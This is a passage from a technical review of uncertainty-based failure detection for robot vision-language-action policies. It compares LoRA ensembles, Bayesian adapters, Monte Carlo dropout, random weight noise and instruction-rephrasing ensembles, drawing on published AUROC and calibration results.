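Many flow-matching policies have a large vision-language part, which processes the observation once per chunk, and a smaller action part, which runs at every integration step. If ensemble members differ only in the action part, the vision-language part can run once and all members can share its stored output, the key-value cache.

Römer and colleagues report that these parts of SmolVLA have 460.2 million and 97.4 million parameters. The table shows how much memory five members would need at two bytes per weight, assuming that an adapter adds 2% to the part it changes.

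| Design | Memory | Vision-language passes per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Five full policies | 5.6 GB | 5 |
| Five adapters throughout the network | 1.2 GB | 5 |
| Five separate action parts | 1.9 GB | 1 |
| Five adapters in the action part | 1.1 GB | 1 |

Unlike members fine-tuned from one checkpoint, separate action parts can start from different random weights, but they all work from the same description of the scene. If the vision-language part gives a cup without a handle the same internal features as an ordinary cup, every action part receives the same input for both, so the action parts cannot disagree more about the unfamiliar cup than about the ordinary one.

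An experiment on the real robot suggests that this limitation matters. Römer and colleagues replaced the second ensemble member with a copy of SmolVLA that had random noise added to its weights. When they added noise only to the action part, the copy could reuse the key-value cache and added just 8% to the policy's computing time, but balanced accuracy in detecting failures reached at most 0.62. Adding suitable noise to the vision-language part as well raised it to between 0.66 and 0.68. A trained second member reached 0.70 with the same number of velocity comparisons.

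The test had 67 failures and 85 successes, so each of these values has a standard error of about four percentage points, although comparing all variants on the same recorded runs makes the differences somewhat more reliable. Random noise may also be a poor substitute for training, since action parts that have each learned from the demonstrations could differ in more informative ways than noisy copies of one. Still, the result favours putting adapters in the vision-language part too, although that gives up the savings from a shared pass.

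### Results from language models and image classifiers

Wang and colleagues report that LoRA ensembles consistently improved both the accuracy and the uncertainty estimates of fine-tuned language models. The ensembles helped both alone and combined with existing regularization techniques, which discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) applies the idea to transformers more generally, giving each member its own low-rank matrices in the attention layers. The paper tests this on image classification, language modelling and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It reports that the adapters outperformed an ensemble of separate networks, and attributes this to their greater diversity in both weights and learned functions. If this also holds for robot policies, an adapter ensemble would perform better than a full one while using fewer computing resources.

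*RewardUQ* (2026) describes two ways to build an ensemble of reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. In one, several small networks take the same features from a shared language model as input. In the other, each member has its own linear output layer and a LoRA adapter in the language model, so the features can differ between members. Robot designers can likewise choose between several action heads and adapters throughout the network.

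These gains may not fully carry over to robots. A classifier ensemble averages its members' probabilities, which is often more accurate than using any single member. A robot usually doesn't get this accuracy gain because it executes one member's action chunk, since averaging two good routes can cause a collision. It instead needs the adapters to disagree more in situations where the policy fails, and better calibration on language tasks is only indirect evidence that they do.

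There seems to be no published test of a trained LoRA ensemble on a VLA. Lee and Har write that low-rank uncertainty methods have received little attention for policies with continuous actions. Römer and colleagues tried several kinds of second ensemble member, but not trained adapters. Lee and Har applied random low-rank changes to π0.5 and got a mean AUROC of 0.866 for failure detection, compared with 0.814 for repeated samples from the unchanged policy. Low-rank differences can therefore produce a useful signal in a VLA, but whether trained ones do better is unknown.

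### Bayesian adapters

Instead of training several adapters, one can train a single adapter and estimate which others would also be plausible. The frozen backbone makes this easier because the posterior only has to cover the adapter's weights.

One way to estimate this posterior is the Laplace approximation. Let φ stand for the adapter's weights and φ̂ for their trained values. Then

p(φ | D) ≈ N(φ̂, H⁻¹)

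where N is a Gaussian distribution and H is the curvature of the training loss at φ̂, including a term for the prior. If changing a weight quickly increases the loss, the data determine it well and the samples stay close to its trained value. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, while a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. For 110 million weights, H would have about 10¹⁶ entries, so practical versions keep only part of it, such as the diagonal.

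Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation (BLoB, 2024) learns a mean and a variance for weights in the adapter during training, drawing a random sample of the weights at each step and adjusting both quantities. Training-free Bayesianization (2025) starts from a trained adapter and looks for the largest amount of random variation in its weights that keeps performance within a set tolerance. Both methods were designed for language models.

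Each of these methods needs only one training run and can then produce as many ensemble members as the robot has time to evaluate. But the members are all variations of one trained adapter, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Separately trained adapters could at least arrive at different solutions.

The weak results of the last-layer Laplace approximation on SmolVLA are a poor guide to how Bayesian adapters would perform, because adapters throughout the network could also express uncertainty about what the images show.

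### Do the adapters disagree enough?

The main worry about adapter ensembles is that members with so much in common will behave almost identically. LoRA normally starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA starts at zero and every member begins as exactly the same policy.

A simplified calculation shows how they come to differ. Take one layer and one training example with input x, for which the layer's output has to change by c. Each member has its own random A and trains only B, by plain gradient descent. Once training has produced the required change, a new input of the same length receives the change

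c · (ρ + √(1 − ρ²) · e)

Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the new input and x. The number e is random and differs between members, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(r − 2), where r is the rank.

At the training input, ρ is 1 and all the members agree. For rank 32, the standard deviation between members is 8% of c at ρ = 0.9 and 18% for an input at right angles to x, so disagreement grows with distance from the training data, as an epistemic score should. At rank 8, the standard deviation for the input at right angles is 41%, so a lower rank produces more disagreement here. Fully fine-tuning W from the same starting point would give every member the same change, c · ρ, and therefore no disagreement. This may help explain the diversity reported for *LoRA-Ensemble*, if the separate networks in that comparison also started from shared weights.

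An adapter that condenses each input to 32 numbers may be unable to fit the many thousands of observations a real policy learns from. Ensemble members with different random matrices would then disagree even on familiar observations. More demonstrations would not reduce this disagreement, because it comes from the adapters' limited capacity. A higher rank reduces the problem but also reduces the variation that comes from random initialization.

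*POETS* (2026) measured diversity in an ensemble of LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The method trains the shared backbone as well as the adapters, which could make the members collapse into one solution, so it gives the adapters a separate learning rate. With the best setting, the members' normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence came close to its maximum of 1 after 5% of training and then slowly declined. This divergence is a rescaled version of the mutual information that defines an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, and a value of 1 means that the members' predictions don't overlap.

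So adapters on a shared backbone can disagree as much as any ensemble. But *POETS* is an optimization method that benefits when its members try different answers early on, whereas imitation learning trains every member towards the same demonstrated actions. A failure detector also shouldn't aim for maximum disagreement, because its score could not distinguish between situations if the members disagreed completely in all of them.

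Another remedy is to train each member on a different sample of the demonstrations. If each sample is drawn with replacement and is as large as the dataset, it omits about 37% of the demonstrations. The number of demonstrations drawn for a task typically varies between members by about 14% if the task has 50 demonstrations and about 45% if it has five, so the members differ most where data are scarce. However, each member learns from fewer distinct demonstrations. To avoid weakening the robot, a designer could train the acting policy on all the data and use samples only for the comparison members.

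Training can also penalize similarity between members. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) cites earlier work on deliberately diverse LoRA ensembles for reward models. A penalty on similar matrices may not make the policies differ, because doubling every entry of A and halving every entry of B changes both matrices but not their product or the policy. A penalty on similar outputs avoids this problem but needs observations on which to compare the members. Penalizing similar outputs on the demonstrations works against learning the correct action, and doing so on unfamiliar scenes can force members to disagree even where the policy would succeed.

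A test on a VLA would therefore have to measure failure detection as well as diversity. It could keep the acting policy in VFD fixed and compare it in turn with a fully fine-tuned second member, one made with an adapter throughout the network, and one made with an adapter only in the action part. If the adapter throughout the network matched the fully fine-tuned member at detecting failures, a robot would not need to store a second full policy, though it would still have to run one.

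## The case for dropout and weight noise in one trained policy

Every adapter in an ensemble needs its own training run. Monte Carlo dropout and weight perturbation avoid this by making random changes to an already trained policy. The robot stores one set of weights and can create as many ensemble members as it has time to run. Their disagreement is informative only if the random changes affect the policy's actions more in situations where the demonstrations don't determine the right action.

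### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. In each training step, every unit in a layer stays on with probability p and otherwise outputs zero, so the network can't rely heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. They run the network T times on the same input, with different random units off each time, and average the outputs. For a single output, their estimate of the variance is

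Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ( (1/T) Σ ŷ_t )²

where ŷ_t is the output of run t. The last two terms are the sample variance of the T outputs. If four runs give 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the sample variance is 0.005. The first term, 1/τ, stands for noise in the data and is the same for every observation. It doesn't change the ranking of observations, so a failure detector can ignore it.

The link to the posterior comes from treating each random pattern of units as a different network. If M is a trained weight matrix and z a random list of zeros and ones, the matrix in use is W = M · diag(z). Dropout therefore defines a probability distribution q(W) over weights. Variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior, searches a family of simple distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. It does so by minimizing

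−E_q[ log p(D | W) ] + KL( q(W) ‖ p(W) )

where p(W) is the prior, which expresses how plausible the weights are before any data arrive. The first term is the prediction error averaged over random patterns, and ordinary dropout training estimates it by drawing a new pattern for each example. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on large weights, which engineers already use under the name weight decay. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore carries out approximate variational inference, whether or not anyone intended it.

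Gal and Ghahramani prove the equivalence in their appendix for networks with dropout before every weight layer. They use a deep Gaussian process, a model that defines probabilities over functions, and their proof covers squared-error and softmax losses. A flow-matching policy learns its velocities with a squared error, so the argument would apply to the velocity at one flow time rather than to the finished chunk. To compare complete chunks, a robot would have to keep each member's dropped units fixed through all ten integration steps, so that each chunk comes from a single network. It would also have to start every member from the same noise, so that differences in noise don't add aleatoric uncertainty to the spread.

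### Why more data need not reduce the spread

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, but dropout with a fixed rate may not. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, show this in a very simple network. Suppose K units each contribute the same weight to the output, and training has matched the average output to a demonstrated action a. The standard deviation across dropout runs is then approximately

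a · √( (1 − p) / (pK) )

For 100 units and a dropout rate of 10% (p = 0.9), this is 3.3% of a. It rises to 10% if the dropout rate is 50%, or if the rate stays at 10% but there are only ten units. The formula does not include the number of demonstrations or how much they differ from one another.

The spread also grows with the size of the action. In this network, an action of 0.5 has a hundred times the variance of an action of 0.05, even if the demonstrations determine both equally well. A robot arm often moves fast through open space and slowly while grasping. If the spread in a VLA also grew with action size, its dropout score would be high during the easy part of the task and low during the hard part.

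Osband and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for any architecture. Duplicating every example in the dataset leaves the average training loss unchanged for any set of weights, so the same weights still minimize it and a fixed dropout rate produces the same spread around them. A Bayesian model that treated 100 copies as 100 separate observations would become much more certain. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, since real demonstrations are never exact copies, but it isolates the problem that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

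*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) also criticizes the shape of the distribution. With two weights, dropout can produce only four networks, one for each combination of on and off. The distribution therefore has several peaks even if the true posterior has one. The engineer chooses the probability p, which determines how probable each peak is. At p = 1 all the probability is on the trained network, and at p = 0 it is all on a network whose weights are zero.

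The choice of dropout rate matters. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that a rate of 0.1 worked best for every image-classifier architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the same rate performed badly for ResNet-18, so the researchers used 0.05. An engineer with a multi-billion-parameter policy would need a lot of compute to repeat training at several rates and find the right one.

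These objections matter most if the variance has to be correct in absolute terms. A failure detector mainly needs the variance to rank observations correctly, and dropout training gives some reason to expect that it will. The squared error averaged over random dropout masks equals the squared error of the mean output plus the variance of the outputs. Training therefore penalizes variance on the demonstrated observations, and a network can reduce it by encoding the same information in many units. Training does not penalize variance on unfamiliar observations, so the variance may be larger there. Keller and colleagues nevertheless warn that with dropout, as with ensembles, the variance can reflect noise in the data, in which case the ranking would be wrong too.

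The usual reply to the criticism is to learn the dropout rate. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) blames the fixed rate for the spread's failure to narrow, and for tuning that takes a lot of compute. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) describes an alternative called Concrete Dropout and proposes its own method for finding the rate. Concrete Dropout replaces each on-or-off decision with a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. The training objective rewards randomness in the units, but this reward stays the same size while the total prediction error grows with the dataset. More data therefore lowers the learned rate and shrinks the spread. A learned rate still applies equally to every observation, so it corrects the overall size of the spread more than the ranking of observations by uncertainty,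 and learning it requires training with dropout.

### Switching dropout on in a policy trained without it

Lee and Har point out that the Bayesian interpretation of dropout depends on training with dropout, and many pretrained VLAs were trained without it. This is the main obstacle for VLAs. Turning dropout on after training still varies the outputs, but they come from damaged versions of the policy.

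A rough calculation shows how much damage dropout can do. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 contributions of similar size, and dropout switches off 10% of them and scales up the rest to compensate. If all the contributions have the same sign, the sum typically changes by about 0.5%. If their signs are random, so that they mostly cancel, it changes by about a third of its typical size. Dropout training pushes a network towards same-sign contributions, because redundancy makes it less sensitive to missing units. Training without dropout doesn't encourage this redundancy, and a transformer trained that way would have such errors in dozens of layers.

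The robot can execute the action chunk from the intact policy and use the damaged versions only for comparison. But if switching off 10% of the units makes those versions fail at tasks the intact policy performs well, their disagreement reflects how fragile the network is and is a poor indicator of gaps in the demonstrations. An engineer could check this by measuring how often the policy succeeds with dropout switched on.

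Fine-tuning with dropout would let the policy adapt to missing units, though the extra regularization might change how well it performs. The resulting spread would still be hard to interpret as a posterior, because most of the policy's knowledge comes from pretraining without dropout. Some fine-tuning set-ups apply dropout only to the inputs of a LoRA adapter. Keeping this dropout on at run time varies the adapter's contribution and leaves the backbone intact, which limits both how much dropout can degrade the policy and how far the members can differ.

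No published work seems to test Monte Carlo dropout on a large VLA. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots*, describe dropout as a widely used, less compute-intensive substitute for full Bayesian inference, but none of the eight uncertainty metrics they test uses it. The closest is execution variability, the standard deviation of the actions across four runs of the policy on the same input.

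### Repeated action sampling

Execution variability doesn't change the weights, so all of the variation comes from how the policy generates actions. By the definitions used here, it measures mainly aleatoric uncertainty, although Valle and colleagues call it a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. It also requires a policy that samples its actions. In six of the twelve task-policy combinations they tested, including all four with OpenVLA, the repeated runs returned identical actions, so the score was useless.

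The other six combinations gave mixed results. The researchers checked whether lower variability went with higher expert ratings of the quality of successful runs. For π0, the rank correlations on four tasks were 0.36, 0.20, −0.08 and 0.68. For another policy, SpatialVLA, the two available correlations were negative. The paper describes only the 0.36 as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.68 over 93 runs. Valle and colleagues advise against the metric, partly because of these results and partly because it added one to three seconds to each inference.

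Their data also show how well variability separates successes from failures. Converted to AUROC, the results for π0 on the four tasks were 0.60, 0.75, 0.48 and 0.76 when the successes were high-quality, and 0.38, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.42 when they were low-quality. Variability across repeated samples therefore sometimes helped distinguish high-quality successes from failures, but barely helped with low-quality ones.

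Sampling is a common baseline for other detectors because it requires no training and no change to the policy. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the total variance of several sampled actions. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE, the entropy score from FIPER, with 32 samples per observation, computed on recordings because drawing so many samples was too slow for live control. On four real tasks with about 80 runs each, the area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.82 and 0.98 for X-VLA, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.95 for π0.5. A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure and a random one scores about the share of runs that fail, so differences in failure rates may explain some of the variation. Still, an uncertainty score that works on one policy may work poorly on another.

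### Random low-rank changes to the weights

Lee and Har also start from one trained policy, but they vary its weights and hold the sampling noise fixed. For member k, they replace a weight matrix W with W + B_k A_k. The added product has the same form as a LoRA adapter, but it is random and untrained. The noise strength σ controls its size.

An earlier version of the method added noise ε to the activations h instead. The next layer then computes W(h + ε) + b = Wh + (b + Wε), so the noise shifts that layer's output by Wε whatever the observation, and only later layers can make the effect depend on what the robot sees. Changing the weights shifts the output by B_k A_k h, which already depends on the observation, so it is closer to comparing different trained models.

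The score for one observation is the variance of the members' actions, averaged over the whole chunk:

u_t = (1 / Hd) Σ_h Σ_i Var_k[ a_k(t + h, i) ]

Here H is the number of actions in the chunk, d is the number of dimensions per action, and a_k(t + h, i) is dimension i of the action that member k plans for h steps ahead. The main experiments use five members.

Each member also keeps the same random change for the whole run, because drawing new changes for every chunk would make the score fluctuate even in an unchanging scene. With fixed changes, a rise in the score means the new observation made the members' plans diverge. The detector then averages the last five scores and compares the result with a threshold fitted to successful runs.

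Lee and Har interpret the members as nearby models that might also be plausible given the data, but adding noise does not check whether they are. The engineer chooses the size of the noise, as with a dropout rate, and more demonstrations reduce the disagreement between members only if they change the trained weights. A Laplace approximation instead uses the training data to determine how far each weight may vary. The case for random changes therefore depends on whether the policy happens to be highly sensitive to its weights in the situations where it fails.

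### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The largest test used π0.5 on twelve LIBERO-PRO suites, which changed object positions, object appearance and the surroundings. It had 500 runs per suite and 6,000 in total. A smaller test on a real arm had 50 runs. The table compares weight noise with repeated sampling, ACE and two novelty detectors, PCA-KMeans and RND. Both detectors compare the policy's internal features with those from familiar runs.

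| Method | AUROC, LIBERO-PRO | Balanced accuracy, LIBERO-PRO | AUROC, real robot | Balanced accuracy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| ACE | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| RND | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |

The comparison with repeated sampling is the cleanest, because both methods compute a variance over five chunks and differ in what they randomize. Weight noise had the higher AUROC in all twelve simulated suites. The gain ranged from 0.010 on one suite with altered objects to 0.156 on the Object suite with changed positions. On that Object suite, repeated sampling scored 0.484, no better than chance, and weight noise scored only 0.640.

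Two members gave weight noise most of its benefit. Its average AUROC was 0.852 with two members, compared with 0.814 for five repeated samples. Three members raised it to 0.860 and four to 0.863. Repeated sampling stayed between 0.806 and 0.816 regardless of the number of samples, so its lower AUROC was not due to too few samples.

Weight noise has a less consistent advantage over ACE. ACE had the higher AUROC in at least six of the twelve suites. Over nine suites, which include every suite with altered objects or surroundings and one with changed positions, ACE averaged 0.885 and weight noise 0.878. The overall lead of weight noise comes from the other three suites with changed positions, where ACE averaged roughly 0.72 and weight noise 0.83. In one failure with changed positions, the arm grasped a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had been in the training scenes. The weight-noise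 score crossed its threshold before the arm failed. A policy that fails this way can produce nearly the same wrong plan from every noise sample, which would leave ACE with little to detect.

Run length may account for part of every AUROC here. A run's score is its highest value, and failed runs usually continue until the time limit, while successful ones stop early. If these values were random and failed runs lasted twice as long, the failed run would have the higher maximum two times out of three, giving an AUROC of 0.67. This affects all the methods, so it matters less for their ranking than for the absolute numbers. Lee and Har partly controlled for it in their activation noise experiments by also computing AUROC from only the first 70% of the maximum run length. Averaged over eight suites, this lowered AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79 for activation noise and from 0.79 to 0.73 for repeated sampling,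 so perturbing the network still gave better results.

On the same eight suites, weight noise averaged 0.84 and activation noise 0.86, but the comparison is rough because the runs differed. Their gains over repeated sampling on the same runs were almost equal, at 0.06 and 0.07. These results give no sign that changing weights detects failures better than changing activations, although changing weights is easier to justify in theory.

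Weight noise also raised alarms later than repeated sampling. In the failures each method caught, the alarm came on average after 56% of the run for weight noise and 49% for sampling. Each average leaves out suites where the method caught too few failures or raised too many false alarms, so the two don't cover exactly the same tests.

For the real-robot experiment, Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of picking up a green cup and placing it in a box. They then tested it with a black cup, recording 30 successes and 20 failures, and calculated every score afterwards from the recorded inputs. Weight noise came second to RND on both measures. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better guide to failure in a constrained, single-task set-up. The black cup alone can't explain RND's result, because it was also present in the successful runs. RND must have responded to something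 that differed between runs, such as unusual arm positions after a missed grasp, or scored better because failed runs were longer.

With so few runs, the AUROC for weight noise has a standard error of about 0.06, so its lead over repeated sampling (0.862 against 0.803) could easily be chance. The experiment shows that the method can work on real hardware, but not how it ranks against the alternatives.

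### Choosing the noise strength

The method depends on a good value for σ, and the best value varied widely. It was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, with an AUROC of 0.892 on standard LIBERO-10 tasks, and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, with an AUROC of 0.958. On the real robot, Lee and Har chose 0.1 for π0.5, a sixth of the best value in simulation.

| Noise strength on the real robot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
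|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with two members | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

At a strength of 0.3, half that used in simulation, failures tended to score lower than successes. An engineer who copied the simulation setting could get a detector that performs worse than chance.

Weak noise should be safer than strong noise. As long as the noise is weak enough for the actions to change in proportion to it, doubling its size quadruples the variance for every observation. The ranking of observations stays the same, and a threshold fitted with the same noise grows by the same factor. This fits the results for OpenVLA-OFT, whose AUROC was stable at noise levels from 0.01 to 0.1. When the noise is too strong, the members stop behaving like the policy, and their disagreement has little to do with the policy's uncertainty. But weak noise is not always best, since the AUROC for π0.5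 in simulation was stable only between 0.5 and 0.6.

Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, and it does leave the policy's weights untouched. But choosing σ by AUROC requires runs with known outcomes, including failures. On the real robot, they used 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup, separate from the test runs. In simulation, they used labelled runs on LIBERO-10, where π0.5 succeeded 95.4% of the time. The method doesn't need failures to train a detector, but it still needs some to choose σ, which weakens its advantage on real hardware.

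Ten failures are also too few to settle the choice of noise strength. At an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error with 10 failures and 20 successes is about 0.10, so the results in the table are enough to rule out very strong noise but not to tell which of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 is best. The choice among those three seems to matter little, though.

A designer could instead choose the strongest noise at which the perturbed policy still reproduces the demonstrations within a set tolerance. This would require no examples of failures, and Training-free Bayesianization uses a similar rule for language-model adapters. Nobody seems to have tested whether noise of that strength is also good for detecting failures in a VLA.

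Random changes might also be less informative than trained ones. Römer and colleagues got slightly better results with a trained second member, which hints at this. Even then, weight noise would remain attractive if the policy's owner can't afford to retrain it.

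## The case for rephrasing the instruction

Dropout and weight noise require access to the policy's internals. A prompt ensemble changes only the instruction, for example from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug". *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) proposes this method to bring a policy's stated confidence closer to its success rate.

### Averaging confidence over 20 wordings

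The method needs a confidence for each wording. For OpenVLA, Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven bins chosen for an action, each the most probable in its dimension:

c = (1/7) Σ_d max_k p_d(k)

where p_d(k) is the probability of bin k in action dimension d. If the chosen bins have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99, the confidence is 0.87. The probability of the whole action is the product of the seven, which is only 0.36. Nothing in training ties either number to success. The confidence is a proxy, based on the idea that a policy in a familiar situation tends both to succeed and to give its chosen bins high probability.

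Before the robot moves, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, writes 20 rephrasings of the instruction. The policy processes the first observation with each rephrasing, and the average of the 20 confidences is the estimate for the run. The robot executes only the action for the original instruction. In the example, if three rephrasings gave 0.82, 0.75 and 0.80, the estimate would be 0.79 instead of 0.87, and the robot would make the same movement. The reasoning is that wording is irrelevant to the task, so any effect it has on confidence is noise, which averaging reduces.

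Zollo and Zemel tested this in simulation with 500 LIBERO runs per suite. They used OpenVLA, two versions of it compressed to 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and three other policies that output tokens. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better on both measures. The last column is the Brier score from using the policy's overall success rate on that suite as the forecast for every run.

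| Policy | Suite | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, ensemble | Brier, original | Brier, ensemble | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | Spatial | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
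| OpenVLA, 8-bit | Object | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | Goal | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.205 | 0.194 | 0.182 |
| OpenVLA, 4-bit | Spatial | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| OpenVLA, 4-bit | Object | 0.091 | 0.066 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| OpenVLA, 4-bit | Goal | 0.161 | 0.146 | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| NORA | Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
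| MolmoAct | Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Rephrasing the instruction reduced calibration error in 11 of the 12 settings. For full-precision OpenVLA, the error fell by 40% on Spatial and Object and by 24% on Goal, but it barely changed for the other three policies. The OpenVLA result held up when GPT-4o-mini received different directions for writing the rephrasings, and more rephrasings generally helped.

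The Brier scores are less encouraging. The constant forecast did better than the ensemble in nine of the 12 settings, and the ensemble led by at most 0.001 in the other three. Unlike the ensemble, the constant forecast requires some recorded runs to estimate the overall success rate. But it contains no information about which runs will fail, so a useful forecast for individual runs should clearly beat it.

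### Why better calibration may not catch more failures

Suppose a policy succeeds in eight of ten runs, with 90% confidence in every run. If rephrasing the instruction lowers every confidence to 80%, the calibration error falls from 0.1 to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.5, because the failures still have the same confidence as the successes.

Something similar may explain much of OpenVLA's improvement. If the policy is overconfident and unfamiliar wording lowers its confidence by about the same amount in every run, calibration improves even though confidence separates successes from failures no better than before. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of its Spatial runs, so its calibration error of 0.162 means its confidence was mostly too low. Rephrasing helped it very little.

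The Brier scores support the same conclusion. The Brier score is roughly the squared calibration error plus a term for how poorly the confidence separates successes from failures. For OpenVLA on Spatial, the squared calibration error fell by about 0.007 and the Brier score by 0.005, so better calibration accounts for the whole gain. The same is true on Goal. The Brier score improved slightly more than the squared calibration error only on Object.

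The estimate also comes before the first action, so it can't reflect a grasp that goes wrong later. Zollo and Zemel separately tracked OpenVLA's confidence during its runs, using only the original instruction. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs tended to be largest about halfway through and closed towards the end. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may still be confident about its next movement, even though it can no longer complete the task. Rephrasing would probably not correct this, since the scene is the same for every wording.

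### Averaged confidence and disagreement

Averaged confidence can stay high when different wordings lead to conflicting actions. Suppose the policy moves left with 100% probability for one wording and right with 100% probability for another. The averaged confidence is 100%, whereas averaging the two probability distributions before choosing an action, as classifier ensembles usually do, would give 50% for each direction. If both wordings make the policy move left with 55% probability, the averaged confidence is low even though the chosen actions agree. Each confidence also applies only to the action chosen for its own wording, which may not be the action the robot executes.

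Disagreement between the actions would be a separate score, and OpenVLA's actions do vary with the wording. Zollo and Zemel compared its first action for each rephrasing with its first action for the original instruction. All six motion values matched in 13% of cases on Spatial, 43% on Object and 10% on Goal. The mean difference, including the many values that didn't change, was 0.045, 0.022 and 0.038 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that did change moved by 0.06 to 0.09 on average, or about 8 to 12 of OpenVLA's bins. The gripper command matched in over 99% of cases, but a robot rarely needs to close its gripper before it has moved.

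Zollo and Zemel do not report whether these differences were larger in runs that failed. Across the three suites, success was higher where agreement was higher. OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of runs on Object, 83% on Spatial and 76% on Goal. But three suites are too few to establish a link, and the agreement on Object may arise only because policies can often do those tasks without using the instruction.

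### What sensitivity to wording measures

In a prompt ensemble, the weights θ stay fixed and only the wording l changes. With x standing for the images and the robot's state, the spread of the actions is

Var_l( E[a | x, l, θ] )

Rephrasing the instruction measures how much one policy's output varies across wordings, while epistemic uncertainty concerns the spread over plausible weights for a single wording. The two overlap when the wording is unfamiliar. If the demonstrations contain only "put the bowl on the plate", they don't determine how a policy should respond to "set the dish on the plate". Separately trained policies may then respond differently to the new sentence, and a single policy may treat the two sentences differently. Demonstrations with more varied instructions would reduce both kinds of spread.

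A prompt ensemble can show no disagreement even when epistemic uncertainty is high. Given a cup without a handle, several policies might grasp it in different ways while each uses the same grasp for every wording. The ensemble can also disagree when epistemic uncertainty is low, if a rephrasing is ambiguous. With two mugs on the table, for example, changing "grab the red mug" to "grab the mug" may change the policy's action.

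### The defence: unfamiliar wording causes failures

A prompt ensemble needs no training, no second set of weights and no examples of failures. Someone who can use a policy only through an online service can still rephrase the instruction and compare the actions. To average confidences, they also need the service to return token probabilities. Flow-matching policies don't produce these probabilities, so it is more practical to measure how much their actions disagree, using the same starting noise for every wording.

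Unfamiliar wording is also a common cause of failure. Fei and colleagues had language models rewrite LIBERO instructions, for example by adding irrelevant conversation or replacing an object's name with a description. The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 61.0%, and OpenVLA's fell from 76.5% to 26.8%. When Römer and colleagues tested SmolVLA policies on the long tasks, changed instructions cut success from 79% to 6%, a larger drop than any visual change caused. Policies encounter little varied language in training. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

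The choice of rephrasings matters, though. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six recent policies on the language changes in LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of paraphrased instructions. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.60. Cosmos Policy came second on LIBERO-Plus with a score of 89.1 but fifth on LIBERO-Para with 70.5. So a policy that acts consistently across one set of rephrasings may fail with another.

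The calibration tests also differ from ordinary use. In LIBERO, the original instruction comes from the demonstrations, so the rephrasings are usually less familiar to the policy. A user might instead give an unfamiliar command with some rephrasings that are close to the training wording. The averaged confidence could then be higher than the policy's confidence in the action it executes. Disagreement between the actions would be a better warning in this case, since the familiar wordings would produce different actions from the user's wording.

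### The objection: some policies ignore the instruction

A policy that ignores its instruction produces the same action for every wording, so it looks certain even when it performs badly. Fei and colleagues tested whether policies follow the instruction by changing the goal to another object in the same scene, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object. The robot might therefore have reached for the soup however the request for tomato sauce was worded.

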